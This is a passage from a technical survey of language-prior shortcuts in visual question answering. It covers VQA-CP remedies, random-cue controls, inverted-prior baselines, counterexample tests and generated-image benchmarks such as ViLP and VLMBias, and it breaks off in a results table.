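Suppose the three models in the banana example from the first section are tested, without retraining, on 10 yellow, 80 green and 10 brown bananas. The model that uses only the prior falls from 80 correct answers to 10, while the model that uses only the image stays at 80. The model that combines the image with the prior falls from 84 to 73, because it still recognises most green bananas but calls every brown one yellow. A drop therefore shows that the learned prior influences the answers, but not that the model ignores the image or lacks the visual information it needed.

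Results for UpDn, the later attention design behind the 2017 Challenge winner, support this. In *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2019) report that its first choice scored 39.7% on VQA-CP v2, while its five highest-ranked answers together scored 80.4%. Yes/no questions inflate the second figure, because five guesses easily include both answers. The published scores by answer type imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% ask for a number and 56% fall under "other". Even if UpDn's top five included every yes/no answer, they must have scored about 72% on the remaining questions, compared with 39% for its first choices. Some of these hits will be luck, since five colour names cover most colour questions. But the right answer was often near the top of the list, with a more common training answer above it.

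VQA-CP is also harder than the banana test, where the training data included some green bananas. A model trained on thousands of "What sport" questions, none with the answer "baseball", may learn that "baseball" isn't an acceptable answer. Part of the drop may come from this gap in the training answers, and comparing the two splits can't separate that part from a failure to rely on the picture.

### GVQA

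Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, GVQA (for "grounded"), whose structure should block the shortcut. For the question "What color is the dog?", a simple rule removes the question type, "What color is the". An attention module, borrowed from SAN, uses the remaining words to find the relevant part of the image, and about 2,000 small classifiers label that part with concepts such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another component takes the whole question without the image and predicts which of 50 clusters the answer belongs to, in this case the colours. The last layers combine the two and return "black". The component that processes the image never receives the question type, so it can't learn that "white" usually follows "What color is the".

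For a yes/no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", GVQA instead extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether the visual classifiers found any.

GVQA scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 25.0% for SAN. It also beat SAN by an average of 7.1 points on four more random splits of the same kind, so the advantage doesn't depend on one particular split. On VQA v2, where the prior is useful, GVQA scored 48.2% and SAN scored 52.0%.

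About nine tenths of GVQA's gain over SAN on VQA-CP v2 came from yes/no questions, where GVQA scored 58.0%. On "other" questions, GVQA scored 22.1% and SAN 21.7%, so separating recognition from plausible answers barely helped with the questions about colours that motivated it. On v1, when Agrawal and colleagues replaced the rule that extracts "shorts" with an LSTM that reads the whole yes/no question, accuracy fell from 39.2% to 27.3%, close to SAN's 26.9%. When they instead stopped training the middle layer to name visual concepts, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 41.0%. The layer of named concepts makes GVQA's errors easier to trace, but its gain came mostly from keeping the wording of yes/no questions away from the component that answers them.

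### Remedies that use a question-only model

Most later remedies kept an ordinary network and changed its training. In RUBi, Cadene and colleagues attach a question-only branch that multiplies the network's scores during training:

f_train(I, Q) = f(I, Q) ⊙ σ(n(Q))

Here f scores each candidate answer, n is a small network that receives only the question, σ maps each output of n to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The loss uses the multiplied scores. After training, Cadene and colleagues remove the question-only branch and use f alone.

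For example, when a banana is yellow, the branch already favours "yellow", so the probability of the right answer rises from 0.80 to 0.94 and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. The network therefore learns little from this easy case. When the banana is green, the branch still shifts the scores towards "yellow", so the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20 and the network learns more.

RUBi raised the accuracy of Cadene and colleagues' own base network from 38.5% to 47.1% on VQA-CP v2 but lowered it by 1.9 points on VQA v2. Resampling the training questions so that each question type had evenly spread answers reached 42.1% on VQA-CP v2. In a separate experiment on v1, Cadene and colleagues also compared the network's attention with maps of where people look. RUBi raised the correlation only from 0.431 to 0.443, compared with agreement of 0.623 between people, and slightly lowered it for one of the two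 other networks they tested.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a bias-only model, which for VQA-CP receives nothing but the question type. They then train the main network in combination with it:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

In this formula, b is the bias-only model's probability for each answer, p is the main network's, and g(x) is a weight that the network learns to set for each question-image pair x. The training loss uses p̂, but at test time the model answers from p alone.

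The simplest version fixes g at 1, so that p̂ is proportional to p times b. In the banana example, the bias-only model gives yellow, green and brown probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. To make the product as accurate as possible, the main network only has to supply how well each colour explains the image. For an image that looks brown, those values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the network on its own would answer "brown". It should then behave like the image-only model from the first section, which loses 4 points on ordinary bananas but none when most bananas are green. This argument assumes that the bias cue and the rest of the input are independent given the answer.

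On VQA-CP v2 the simple product hardly helped, scoring 39.9% compared with 39.2% for ordinary training. Clark and colleagues' Learned-Mixin, which learns the weight g, raised accuracy to about 49%. The network can then reduce the prior's influence where it predicts the prior will fail. For "How many animals?" with the answer "2", g was 5.61, and for "How many birds?" with the answer "17" it was 0.17. But the network can also set g to zero and absorb the prior into p, which defeats the purpose. To prevent this, Learned-Mixin +H penalises the entropy of softmax(g(x) log b), which keeps the bias-only model influential. It reached 52.0%, though Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test set, which they call an important caveat.

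### Remedies that use human attention

Two other methods try to improve grounding directly. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used maps of the image regions that people found relevant, which they had for 6% of the training data. People had made these maps by sharpening parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. HINT compares them with the network's sensitivity to each region, which is the sum of the entries in the gradient

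∂P(a | I, Q) / ∂vᵢ

where vᵢ is the vector for region i and a is an answer. This measures how much the probability of the answer responds to small changes in the region. HINT adds a penalty whenever the network ranks two regions differently from people.

Wu and Mooney observed that a network can be sensitive to the right region and still give the wrong answer. For example, a sink should count towards "bathroom", but in a network trained mostly on bedrooms, it may also raise the score of "bedroom". Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), first strengthens the influence of an important object on the correct answer. It then reduces that object's influence on up to five wrong answers that rank above the correct one. Before this training, 35.5% of test questions had a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key object than the correct answer was. Afterwards, 19.6% did.

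The important objects can come from human attention maps, people's written explanations, or the nouns in the question and answer. Using the nouns needs no further human work and still gave 48.5% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 49.5% for written explanations.

Broken down by answer type, the gains from all these methods look much alike. The last three columns give scores on VQA-CP v2.

| Method | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) |
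|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, ordinary training | 63.5 | 39.7 | 42.7 | 11.9 | 46.1 |
| GVQA | 48.2 | 31.3 | 58.0 | 13.7 | 22.1 |
| RUBi | 61.2 | 47.1 | 68.7 | 20.3 | 43.2 |
| Learned-Mixin | 63.3 | 48.8 | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 56.4 | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| HINT | 62.5 | 47.7 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 46.3 |
| SCR | 62.2 | 49.5 | 72.4 | 10.9 | 48.0 |

The methods in the last five rows score 26 to 30 points higher than UpDn on yes/no questions, but between 2.9 points lower and 1.9 points higher on "other" questions. Better grounding should have helped with colours, objects and counting at least as much as with yes/no questions.

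### Random attention maps work as well as human ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the human cues were responsible for the gains of HINT and SCR. They trained both methods with the normal cues, with inverted cues that marked the irrelevant regions as important, and with random numbers. The random numbers stayed fixed in one condition; in the other, they changed with every pass through the data, so no region was consistently marked as important.

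| Cues | HINT, test (%) | SCR, test (%) | HINT, training (%) | SCR, training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| From people | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

The test scores differed by at most 0.2 points within each method, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. HINT with human cues and HINT with changing random cues were both right or both wrong on 91.9% of questions.

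Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to forgetting. All versions lost accuracy on the training data, which in their view weakened the priors. In VQA-CP v2, the more common answer to yes/no questions is "no" in training and "yes" in the test, so a model can gain accuracy just by answering "no" less often.

To check this, they replaced the cues with a loss that has nothing to do with images:

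L = BCE(P, A) + λ BCE(P, 0)

P contains the network's scores for all candidate answers and A the correct scores. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each candidate as a separate yes/no decision. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second pushes every score towards zero, including the correct answer's. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9% on the test. Accuracy rose from 41.1% to 69.8% on yes/no questions but by only 0.6 points on "other" questions, and it fell slightly on number questions.

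The choice of training questions might instead explain the random-cue result. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that human attention maps exist for only some training questions, and that the answers to these happen to be distributed more like those in the test set. Every version of HINT trained on that subset, so all of them could have benefited from it. But the zero-score loss also reached 48.2% when Shrestha and colleagues applied it to the whole training set, so the subset can't fully explain the result.

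The human cues had some effect on grounding. With them, the rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and the human maps was 0.10, which is still very low, compared with about 0.05 with random cues and 0.01 for UpDn. In 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant.

Shrestha and colleagues recommend that researchers report training accuracy alongside test accuracy, since a grounded model should do well on both. This check is useful, but we should expect some loss in training accuracy. The image-only banana model loses 4 points on ordinary bananas because it no longer uses a helpful prior, even though its visual recognition is sound. A loss of 10 points, as with HINT, is harder to explain this way. Shrestha and colleagues also ask for synthetic datasets in which the relevant region is known for every question, and for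 tasks that test grounding directly, such as drawing boxes around whatever a phrase describes.

### Guessing from the inverted prior

Forgetting helps so much because of how the split works. Most yes/no question types have only two common answers, so if the "no" group of a type is in the training set, its "yes" group is probably in the test set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* shows more generally that the test distribution of answers for a given question type is roughly the inverse of the training distribution.

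The paper's simplest demonstration uses no image or neural network. It counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in training, discards very rare answers, and picks an answer at random with probability proportional to the reciprocal of its count. This scores 83.3% on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP v2 and 49.3% on the number questions, both higher than any published method in the comparison. It gets almost every "other" question wrong because there are too many possible answers, but its overall score of 31.8% is still slightly above GVQA's.

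More than 99% of the time, a program can tell from a question's text which of the three answer types it needs. Inverted guessing could therefore answer the yes/no and number questions, and an UpDn network without any remedy for bias could answer the rest. Given each type's share of the questions, this combination would score about 56%, four points above Learned-Mixin +H.

Two further baselines use a trained network. One always outputs UpDn's second-ranked answer instead of its top one. The other, the random-image regulariser, pairs training questions with the wrong images and penalises the network for still giving the correct answers, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The table also shows accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, so their answers follow the training distribution.

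| Method | Held-out training questions (%) | Test, all (%) | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Inverted random guessing | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| UpDn, favourite answer rejected | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |

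Rejecting the favourite answer is plainly a bad idea for any real use, and it still improves the overall test score.

None of this proves that RUBi or Learned-Mixin inverts the prior, and neither was given the test distribution. But Clark and colleagues observed inversion in their own experiment, on synthetic data from a text-only task with three classes. When the bias cue was random, a network trained with the simple product gave the class indicated by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased network would have given it 33%. The network had learned to subtract the bias-only model's contribution, and continued to do so when used alone. Learned-Mixin gave 34.5% and so avoided the problem there. Whether it also does on VQA-CP is less clear, since its gains there come from the yes/no questions, where inversion improves accuracy most.

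The same doubt applies to apparent evidence of grounding. Cadene and colleagues report results for the question "Is this person skiing?", whose answer is mostly "yes" in training and mostly "no" in the test set. RUBi answered "no" 80% of the time, while their base network almost always answered "yes". RUBi may have detected that the skis were missing, or it may have learned to avoid answering "yes".

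*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* criticizes three practices. Many methods exploit the known construction of the split, and some, such as Learned-Mixin, use the question types that define it. Many researchers choose settings or stop training according to the test score, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Many also check performance on ordinary data by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2, where yes and no are much more evenly balanced and an inverting method does less harm. With λ = 12, the second copy loses only 2.7 points compared with UpDn, while the model tested on VQA-CP loses 10.5 on the held-out questions.

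Given these objections, researchers should hold out 8,000 training questions and test the same trained model on them and on the test set. They should concentrate on "other" questions, which are hard to get right by guessing. They should also tune baselines as carefully as new methods, average small gains over several runs, and show that strengthening the remedy increases its effect. VQA-CP breaks only the link between question type and answer, so multimodal shortcuts can still work on it. Future benchmarks should therefore vary the strength and type of the shift.

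On "other" questions alone, the remedies produce modest gains. The random-image regulariser raised accuracy from 46.0% to 48.0% but lowered it by 2.3 points on held-out questions. Unshuffling raised accuracy by 4.7 points and lowered held-out accuracy by 0.8, although it too worked best when it had the question types. Inversion is unlikely to explain such gains, which may reflect a real shift towards using the image.

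### Measuring grounding separately from accuracy

Later work stopped inferring grounding from accuracy and measured both. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, propose that an ideal test would satisfy the rule

correct answer → correct reasoning and correct grounding

so that correct answers with bad grounding should be close to zero. The arrow goes only one way. A model can look at the right region and still answer wrongly, which means that better grounding need not raise accuracy.

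They checked this on about 15,000 VQA-CP v2 questions whose relevant image regions were known. UpDn answered 14.2% of them correctly with good grounding and 36.2% correctly with bad grounding, so 72% of its correct answers had bad grounding. The figure was 78% for LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images and text. These shares depend on the grounding measure and on the quality of the annotated regions. But Shrestha and colleagues found much the same with a different measure, and together the two results make it hard to treat a high VQA-CP score as proof that a model uses the relevant evidence.

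Grounding is still relevant to accuracy. Reich and Schultz cite earlier findings that well-grounded answers are more likely to be correct, and that grounding matters more when the test distribution differs from training. In their own comparisons, shortcuts worked less well on shifted tests than on ordinary ones. On GQA, a dataset of questions generated from detailed scene annotations, a changing-prior split reduced UpDn's correct but badly grounded answers from 45.9% to 29.7% of all questions.

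Reich and Schultz also built a stricter test, GQA-AUG. It keeps a question whose answer is an object, such as "cat", and alters the representation of the image so that the answer becomes "dog" or "bird". Four trained models, including UpDn and LXMERT, scored 40–43% on the original questions and 14–21% on the altered ones. Correct answers with bad grounding fell to 4–6% of all questions, which Reich and Schultz take as a sign that the test works. But the models got so few questions right that these were still 20–38% of their correct answers.

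The same models then reached 59–64% after training on image representations that always contained accurate information about the relevant objects. The answer distribution in training stayed the same, so this recovery can't come from an inverted prior, and only 5–7% of the correct answers now had bad grounding. This is much better evidence that the models use the visual input than a higher VQA-CP score. Any claim about vision is limited, though, because the "image" in these experiments was a list of detected objects and their locations, with the objects' names and attributes encoded by Reich and Schultz as word vectors. The models learned to use visual input that had already been translated into words.

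### Pretrained models and the need to retrain

These experiments depend on control over the training data. "Tennis" is the wrong guess in the VQA-CP test because the experimenter made it the common answer in training. When Reich and Schultz tested LXMERT, they had to repeat its pretraining for each dataset to preserve the intended distributions. Almost nobody can do that for a current VLM, whose language model may have learned about sports from a large part of the public internet.

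A VQA-CP score is hard to interpret if the model hasn't been retrained on the VQA-CP training set. The test questions all come from VQA's public training and validation data, so a VLM may already have been trained on them and their answers. Even if it hasn't, its prior for "What sport" questions comes from its own training, and "baseball" may already be one of its most likely answers. If one fine-tuned a VLM on the VQA-CP training set, a large drop in accuracy would show that fine-tuning can teach it a harmful prior. A small drop could mean that the model relies on the image, but also that it memorized the test questions or that its earlier prior persisted through fine-tuning. For a finished model, it is easier to find out which answer it favours from the question alone and then test it on an image where that answer is wrong.

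## Counterexamples and images that contradict expectations

For older VQA systems, researchers could search the training data for likely shortcuts and then look for images where those shortcuts fail. They rarely have the training data for current VLMs, so they start from common knowledge, such as that chickens have two legs, and make images that contradict it.

### Rules mined from the training data

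Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched VQA v2 for simple rules that predict the answer from words in the question, objects in the image, or both. The validation questions on which these rules fail make up their test, VQA-CE (CE stands for "counterexamples"). They built it as follows:

1. Turn each training example into a list of binary items. These record which of about 13,000 words the question contains, which of 1,600 kinds of object a detector finds in the image, and which of 3,000 answers is correct. The list leaves out the order of the words and the position of the objects.
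2. Find all combinations of items that occur together in at least about eight training examples.
3. Turn each combination that includes an answer into a rule, which gives that answer whenever the other items are present. The rule's support is the number of examples it applies to, and its confidence is the share of those it gets right.
4. Discard rules with a confidence below 30%. If two rules have the same conditions, keep the more confident one. If a rule only adds conditions to another rule with the same answer, and is less confident, discard it.
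5. Apply the remaining rules to the validation set. A question is a counterexample if at least one rule applies to it and every rule that applies gives a wrong answer. It is "easy" if at least one of them gives the right answer.

One of the rules gives "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It applies to 667 training questions and gets 98% of them right. In the validation set it applies to 291 questions and gets all but three right. One exception is "What sport field is in the background?", where the correct answer is "soccer".

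The search produced about 1.12 million rules, more than twice the number of training examples, because many rules overlap. About 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the remaining 90%, about a million, combine the two. There are far more ways to combine words with objects than to combine words alone, so this share doesn't measure how often models use mixed rules. But mixed rules also predict better. For 92% of examples, the most confident rule that applies is mixed.

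### Accuracy where the rules fail

About 30% of the validation questions (63,298) are counterexamples and 69% are easy. Dancette and colleagues left out the few questions that no rule covers. They trained every system in the table on the ordinary VQA v2 training set. The first row is a classifier that combines the best rules by weighted vote. The last six rows are remedies applied to UpDn.

| System | All questions (%) | Counterexamples (%) | Easy questions (%) |
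|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules, combined | 42.3 | 0.0 | 61.1 |
| Image only | 23.7 | 1.6 | 33.6 |
| Question only | 44.1 | 11.6 | 58.6 |
| SAN | 55.6 | 26.6 | 68.5 |
| UpDn | 63.5 | 33.9 | 76.7 |
| BLOCK | 63.9 | 32.9 | 77.7 |
| ViLBERT | 67.8 | 39.2 | 80.5 |
| RUBi | 61.9 | 32.3 | 75.0 |
| Zero-score loss | 63.0 | 33.3 | 76.2 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | 61.2 | 34.3 | 73.1 |
| Learned-Mixin +H with synthetic counterfactuals | 53.6 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
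| Learning from Failure | 63.6 | 34.3 | 76.6 |
| Random-image regulariser | 63.3 | 34.4 | 76.2 |

The four standard models score about 30 points lower on the counterexamples than on all questions. This gap overstates the effect of shortcuts, because most yes/no questions are in the easy set and the counterexamples would be harder for any model. Some counterexamples also come from detector errors, such as a scooter labelled as a skateboard. But the pattern was much the same when Dancette and colleagues used the dataset's own object labels instead of the detector's. They also checked counterexamples by hand and found that only a minority were ambiguous or wrongly annotated.

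The differences between UpDn and its remedies are easier to interpret because all the models answer the same questions. None of the remedies gained more than half a point on the counterexamples. The random-image regulariser, which had raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP by more than 15 points, gained only 0.5 points. RUBi, which Cadène and Dancette had both worked on, lost 1.7 points. This fits the suspicion that much of the progress on VQA-CP came from inverting the prior, which doesn't help when the test answers follow the training distribution. Most of these methods also target what a model can learn from the question alone, so there was little reason to expect them to remove shortcuts that involve the image.

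BLOCK combines the question and image vectors through a richer multiplicative operation than UpDn. It scored 1.0 point higher than UpDn on the easy questions and 1.0 point lower on the counterexamples. Dancette and colleagues suggest that BLOCK's fusion captures shortcuts better. A one-point difference is weak evidence for that, but it is a reason not to assume that more elaborate fusion gives better grounding.

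### Shortcuts that depend on both inputs

The models' errors are better evidence of shortcuts than their accuracy. Dancette and colleagues looked for rules whose answers a model repeats even when they are wrong. One rule gives "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the image contains a man, a hand and a surfboard. It is wrong for seven of the 55 validation questions it applies to. UpDn and ViLBERT answered "surfing" to all 55, while a question-only model did so for just 13. Agreement on all 55 would be hard to explain by luck, but luck could explain a few of the perfect matches for rules that apply to only five or six questions, because there are so many rules to choose from.

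The tennis rule shows why this matters for claims about cross-modal concepts. Let t be 1 if the question contains "what" and "sport", and 0 otherwise. Let r be 1 if the image contains a racket, and 0 otherwise. The rule's score for "tennis" is s(t, r) = t × r. If the score were a sum of a text part and an image part, the combination

s(1, 1) − s(1, 0) − s(0, 1) + s(0, 0)

would always be zero. For the tennis rule it is 1, so the rule has a genuine cross-modal interaction, and a measure such as additive projection could detect it. The rule also fails without the image, and removing the racket changes its answer. Yet it would still answer "tennis" to the question about the soccer field, because it ignores the words "field" and "background" and has no information about where anything is. Dependence on both inputs is therefore not proof of grounding.

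A racket is good evidence when someone asks what sport a player is playing, and a person would use it too. The rule becomes a shortcut only because the model also applies it to questions about something else. The rule has only three exceptions in 291 questions, so training on ordinary data does very little to teach a model the difference.

GQA-OOD also tests already trained models on natural images, so they don't need to be retrained as they would for VQA-CP. According to Dancette and colleagues, it selects the GQA validation and test questions whose answers are rare for their question type. A model that relies on the question's wording should do badly on these. But a rare answer may also be harder to recognise because the model had fewer examples of it. Since GQA-OOD selects answers by question type alone, it leaves mixed rules like the one for tennis largely untested.

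### Generated images with unexpected answers

Natural images that contradict strong expectations are scarce, as Goyal and colleagues found when they looked for bananas that weren't yellow. Image generators can now supply them. Luo, Cao and colleagues used DALL·E 3 and Flux to build ViLP (*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, 2025), which has 300 questions with three images each. One image shows the answer that the wording suggests, and the other two show unexpected answers. For example, a question about the tall animal with the longest neck suggests a giraffe, but the image might show a camel or an elephant with an even longer neck.

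With aₑ for the expected answer and aᵤ for an unexpected one, the design aims for

P(aₑ|Q) high, P(aᵤ|Q) low, P(aᵤ|Q, I) high, P(aₑ|Q, I) low

where I is the image made for aᵤ. Luo and colleagues used human expectations as their guide to these probabilities and filtered the images by hand. Sometimes they had to generate hundreds to get one that fitted. In the main version of the test, a statement of fact that points to the expected answer comes before each question. A second version leaves out the fact. All answers are single words, which a program checks against lists of synonyms.

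| Respondent | Unexpected answers, with fact (%) | Expected answers, with fact (%) | Unexpected answers, without fact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3 | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 0.0 | 92.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0 | 84.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 91.0 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5 | 79.3 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.3 | 81.0 | 41.5 |

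In the text-only row, GPT-4o gives the expected answer 92% of the time and never an unexpected one, so the questions work as intended, at least for GPT-4o. With the images, it gets two thirds of the unexpected answers right, and those answers must depend on the images. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the images than a high score on an ordinary benchmark.

The errors are harder to interpret. GPT-4o may have said "giraffe" because of the question or because it failed to recognise a strange-looking animal, and the score is the same either way. Some errors have nothing to do with vision. Cambrian-1-8B scored only 8.7% on the unexpected answers, but in 62% of cases it didn't follow the instruction to answer in one word. Luo and colleagues reviewed those responses by hand and put its accuracy at 47.9%.

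The added facts didn't always mislead the models. Removing them raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score on the unexpected answers by 6 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 10. Luo and colleagues suggest that the facts clarify what sort of answer the question calls for. If so, they provide what Niu and colleagues called good language context while also pushing the model towards the wrong answer, and which effect is stronger depends on the model.

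Luo and colleagues also tried to train models to rely less on text. Their method, Image-DPO, uses pairs with the same question and answer but different images, one intact and the other blurred, pixelated or edited. The training makes the answer more probable with the intact image than with the corrupted one, relative to an earlier copy of the model. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the unexpected answers from 29.7% to 34.2%. A version that also used corrupted images, but was trained to prefer good answers over bad ones instead of contrasting the images, reached 31%. This suggests that contrasting the images helps, though the model still gets most of the unexpected answers wrong.

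### Counting in altered versions of familiar images

The wording of ViLP's questions pushes the model towards a particular answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", and images in which something familiar has been altered. Its test, VLMBias, contains 464 pictures, each at three sizes. Vo, Dang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

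| Images | What the test varies | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed number of stripes, circles or similar elements | 6.1 |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3 |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) positions | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions | Original versions, and versions with the opposite answer | 50.9 |
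| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 |

The average over the seven tasks is 17.1%. The illusion task raises this average because its questions have only two possible answers and half of its illusions are unaltered. Without that task, the average is 11.4%. Across the benchmark, 75.7% of the models' answers were the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or, for the grids, from the surrounding cells. They call this share the bias rate.

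The models did no better when a question mentioned the number. On questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", they were right every time about the original images but 25.1% of the time about the altered ones, where random guessing would have been right half the time. Telling the models to double-check their answers raised counting accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points.

People who viewed the images for a limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. They counted the animals' legs almost perfectly after two seconds. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5 and Grok-4, which failed in similar ways. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

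Vo and colleagues attribute the errors to knowledge that the models learned largely from text. But the question about legs doesn't name the animal, so a model has to recognise a chicken or a dog in the picture to choose between "two" and "four". The expected answer therefore comes from a multimodal shortcut, in which the words "how many legs" and a visible chicken together lead to "two". The model correctly identifies the animal from the image but doesn't base its answer on the legs.

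Vo and colleagues generated the patterned grids from scratch, so no model could have memorised them. In most cells, the number of dots or tally marks depends on the cell's distance from the edge, but one cell breaks the pattern. When models miscounted that cell, 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. Here the expectation came from the rest of the image, so not every error of this kind comes from a language prior.

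### Whether altered images are harder to see

A model might fail on a five-legged dog because it doesn't detect the fifth leg. This is a serious objection to any test with generated or altered images, and some of Vo and colleagues' results support it. The models scored 17.6% on shoe logos but 0.4% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture. They also did slightly worse with birds than with mammals, and Vo and colleagues suggest that birds' thinner legs are harder to detect.

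The models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly, but this doesn't settle the matter, because anyone who knows that dogs have four legs can do that without counting. The human score doesn't help much either, since an image that is clear to people may still be unclear to a model.

The high bias rate is more informative, but it has two weaknesses. First, Vo and colleagues always added a leg to the animals, so a model that counts carefully but misses one leg also gives the expected answer. Second, as with the brown bananas in the first section, a model with imperfect vision should give weight to what it expects. Five-legged dogs are so rare that even a model with quite good vision would usually be right to treat a count of five as a mistake, although "four" is wrong for this picture.

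Varying the longer side of the images between 384 and 1,152 pixels had only a marginal effect, so low resolution alone does not explain the errors. Vo and colleagues also added a strip above each image with the name of its subject, such as "Adidas", which lowered accuracy from 17.1% to 12.6%. The rest of the image was unchanged, so the name probably strengthened the expectation, but without a control using an irrelevant word, distraction cannot be ruled out.

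Removing the background had the largest effect, raising accuracy to 38.1% and lowering the bias rate to 35.1%. Biased answers are wrong by definition, so the remaining 26.8% of answers were wrong but not biased.

| | Correct (%) | Expected but wrong (%) | Other wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With background | 17.1 | 75.7 | 7.3 |
| Without background | 38.1 | 35.1 | 26.7 |

When the background was removed, the share of expected answers fell by 41 points, while correct answers rose by only 21 and other wrong answers by about 19. The models often couldn't count the elements even without the familiar setting. Removing the background may also make the relevant part easier to find, so a weaker expectation may not explain all of the 21-point gain.

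The most direct control is a linear probe. Vo and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate four-legged from five-legged mammals using the activations of LLaVA-OneVision-S, an open VLM whose language model has half a billion parameters. The probe was 95.3% accurate on the image encoder's output, 91.2% after the connector and 89.1% in the language model's last layer. The VLM itself was 49.7% accurate and answered "four" for almost every five-legged animal. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

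The probe shows that some difference between the two kinds of image reaches the last layer, but that difference may not be the number of legs. If the five-legged images were made the same way as those in the main test, an image editor added the fifth leg to a finished picture, and a probe trained on 5,598 images might recognise traces of the editing. Cropping the images to the legs, which left the probe at 96.0%, would not remove those traces.

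A second set of images avoids this problem by showing four or five plain rectangles, for which there is no familiar number. The probe was 100% accurate in the last layer, but the VLM got only 65.5% right. So this model fails to use clearly readable information even when no expectation competes with it. It does better on rectangles than on animals, which is consistent with a harmful prior, but prior knowledge overriding the visual information can't be the whole explanation. This result comes from one very small model, and the five commercial models may fail for other reasons.

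Comparisons between models also give some evidence that expectations affect the answers. Among the open Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models, the larger ones tended to do worse and had bias rates about 1.26 times as high as the smaller ones. If poor vision were the main problem, one would expect the larger models to do better. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which were trained to count, averaged 36.0% accuracy, so at least some models can get more of the answers from these images.

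The main concern about ViLP is that its artificial-looking images may cause the errors. Luo and colleagues generated more realistic versions of some images and found that these could make the task harder, which suggests that the artificial style did not cause the errors. The models also did well on the generated images with expected answers, but this is weak evidence that the images showed their content clearly, because GPT-4o could guess most of those answers without an image.

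A cleaner test would compare images that need the same visual judgment but differ in the answer the model's training favors. One could ask a model to count the legs on dogs and invented creatures drawn with the same outlines and sizes, half of each with four legs and half with five. If the model counted well on the creatures and poorly only on the five-legged dogs, the visibility of the legs could not explain the difference.

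### Changing the question and keeping the image

Another approach is to leave the images unaltered and vary the questions. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write four new questions and answers for each. Human reviewers then checked the answers. The first question is a harder version of the original. The second merges several smaller questions about details of the image, and the third merges the original question with smaller ones from a longer chat. Gemini wrote the fourth, called Vision-Grounded, from the image alone. Since the images are the same throughout, any change in accuracy must come from the questions.

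Singla and colleagues tested eleven models with the images and six of the open ones without them. A language model judged the answers.

| Model | Original question, with image (%) | Vision-Grounded, with image (%) | Original question, no image (%) | Vision-Grounded, no image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3 | 35.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 31.6 | – | – |
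| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 33.3 | – | – |
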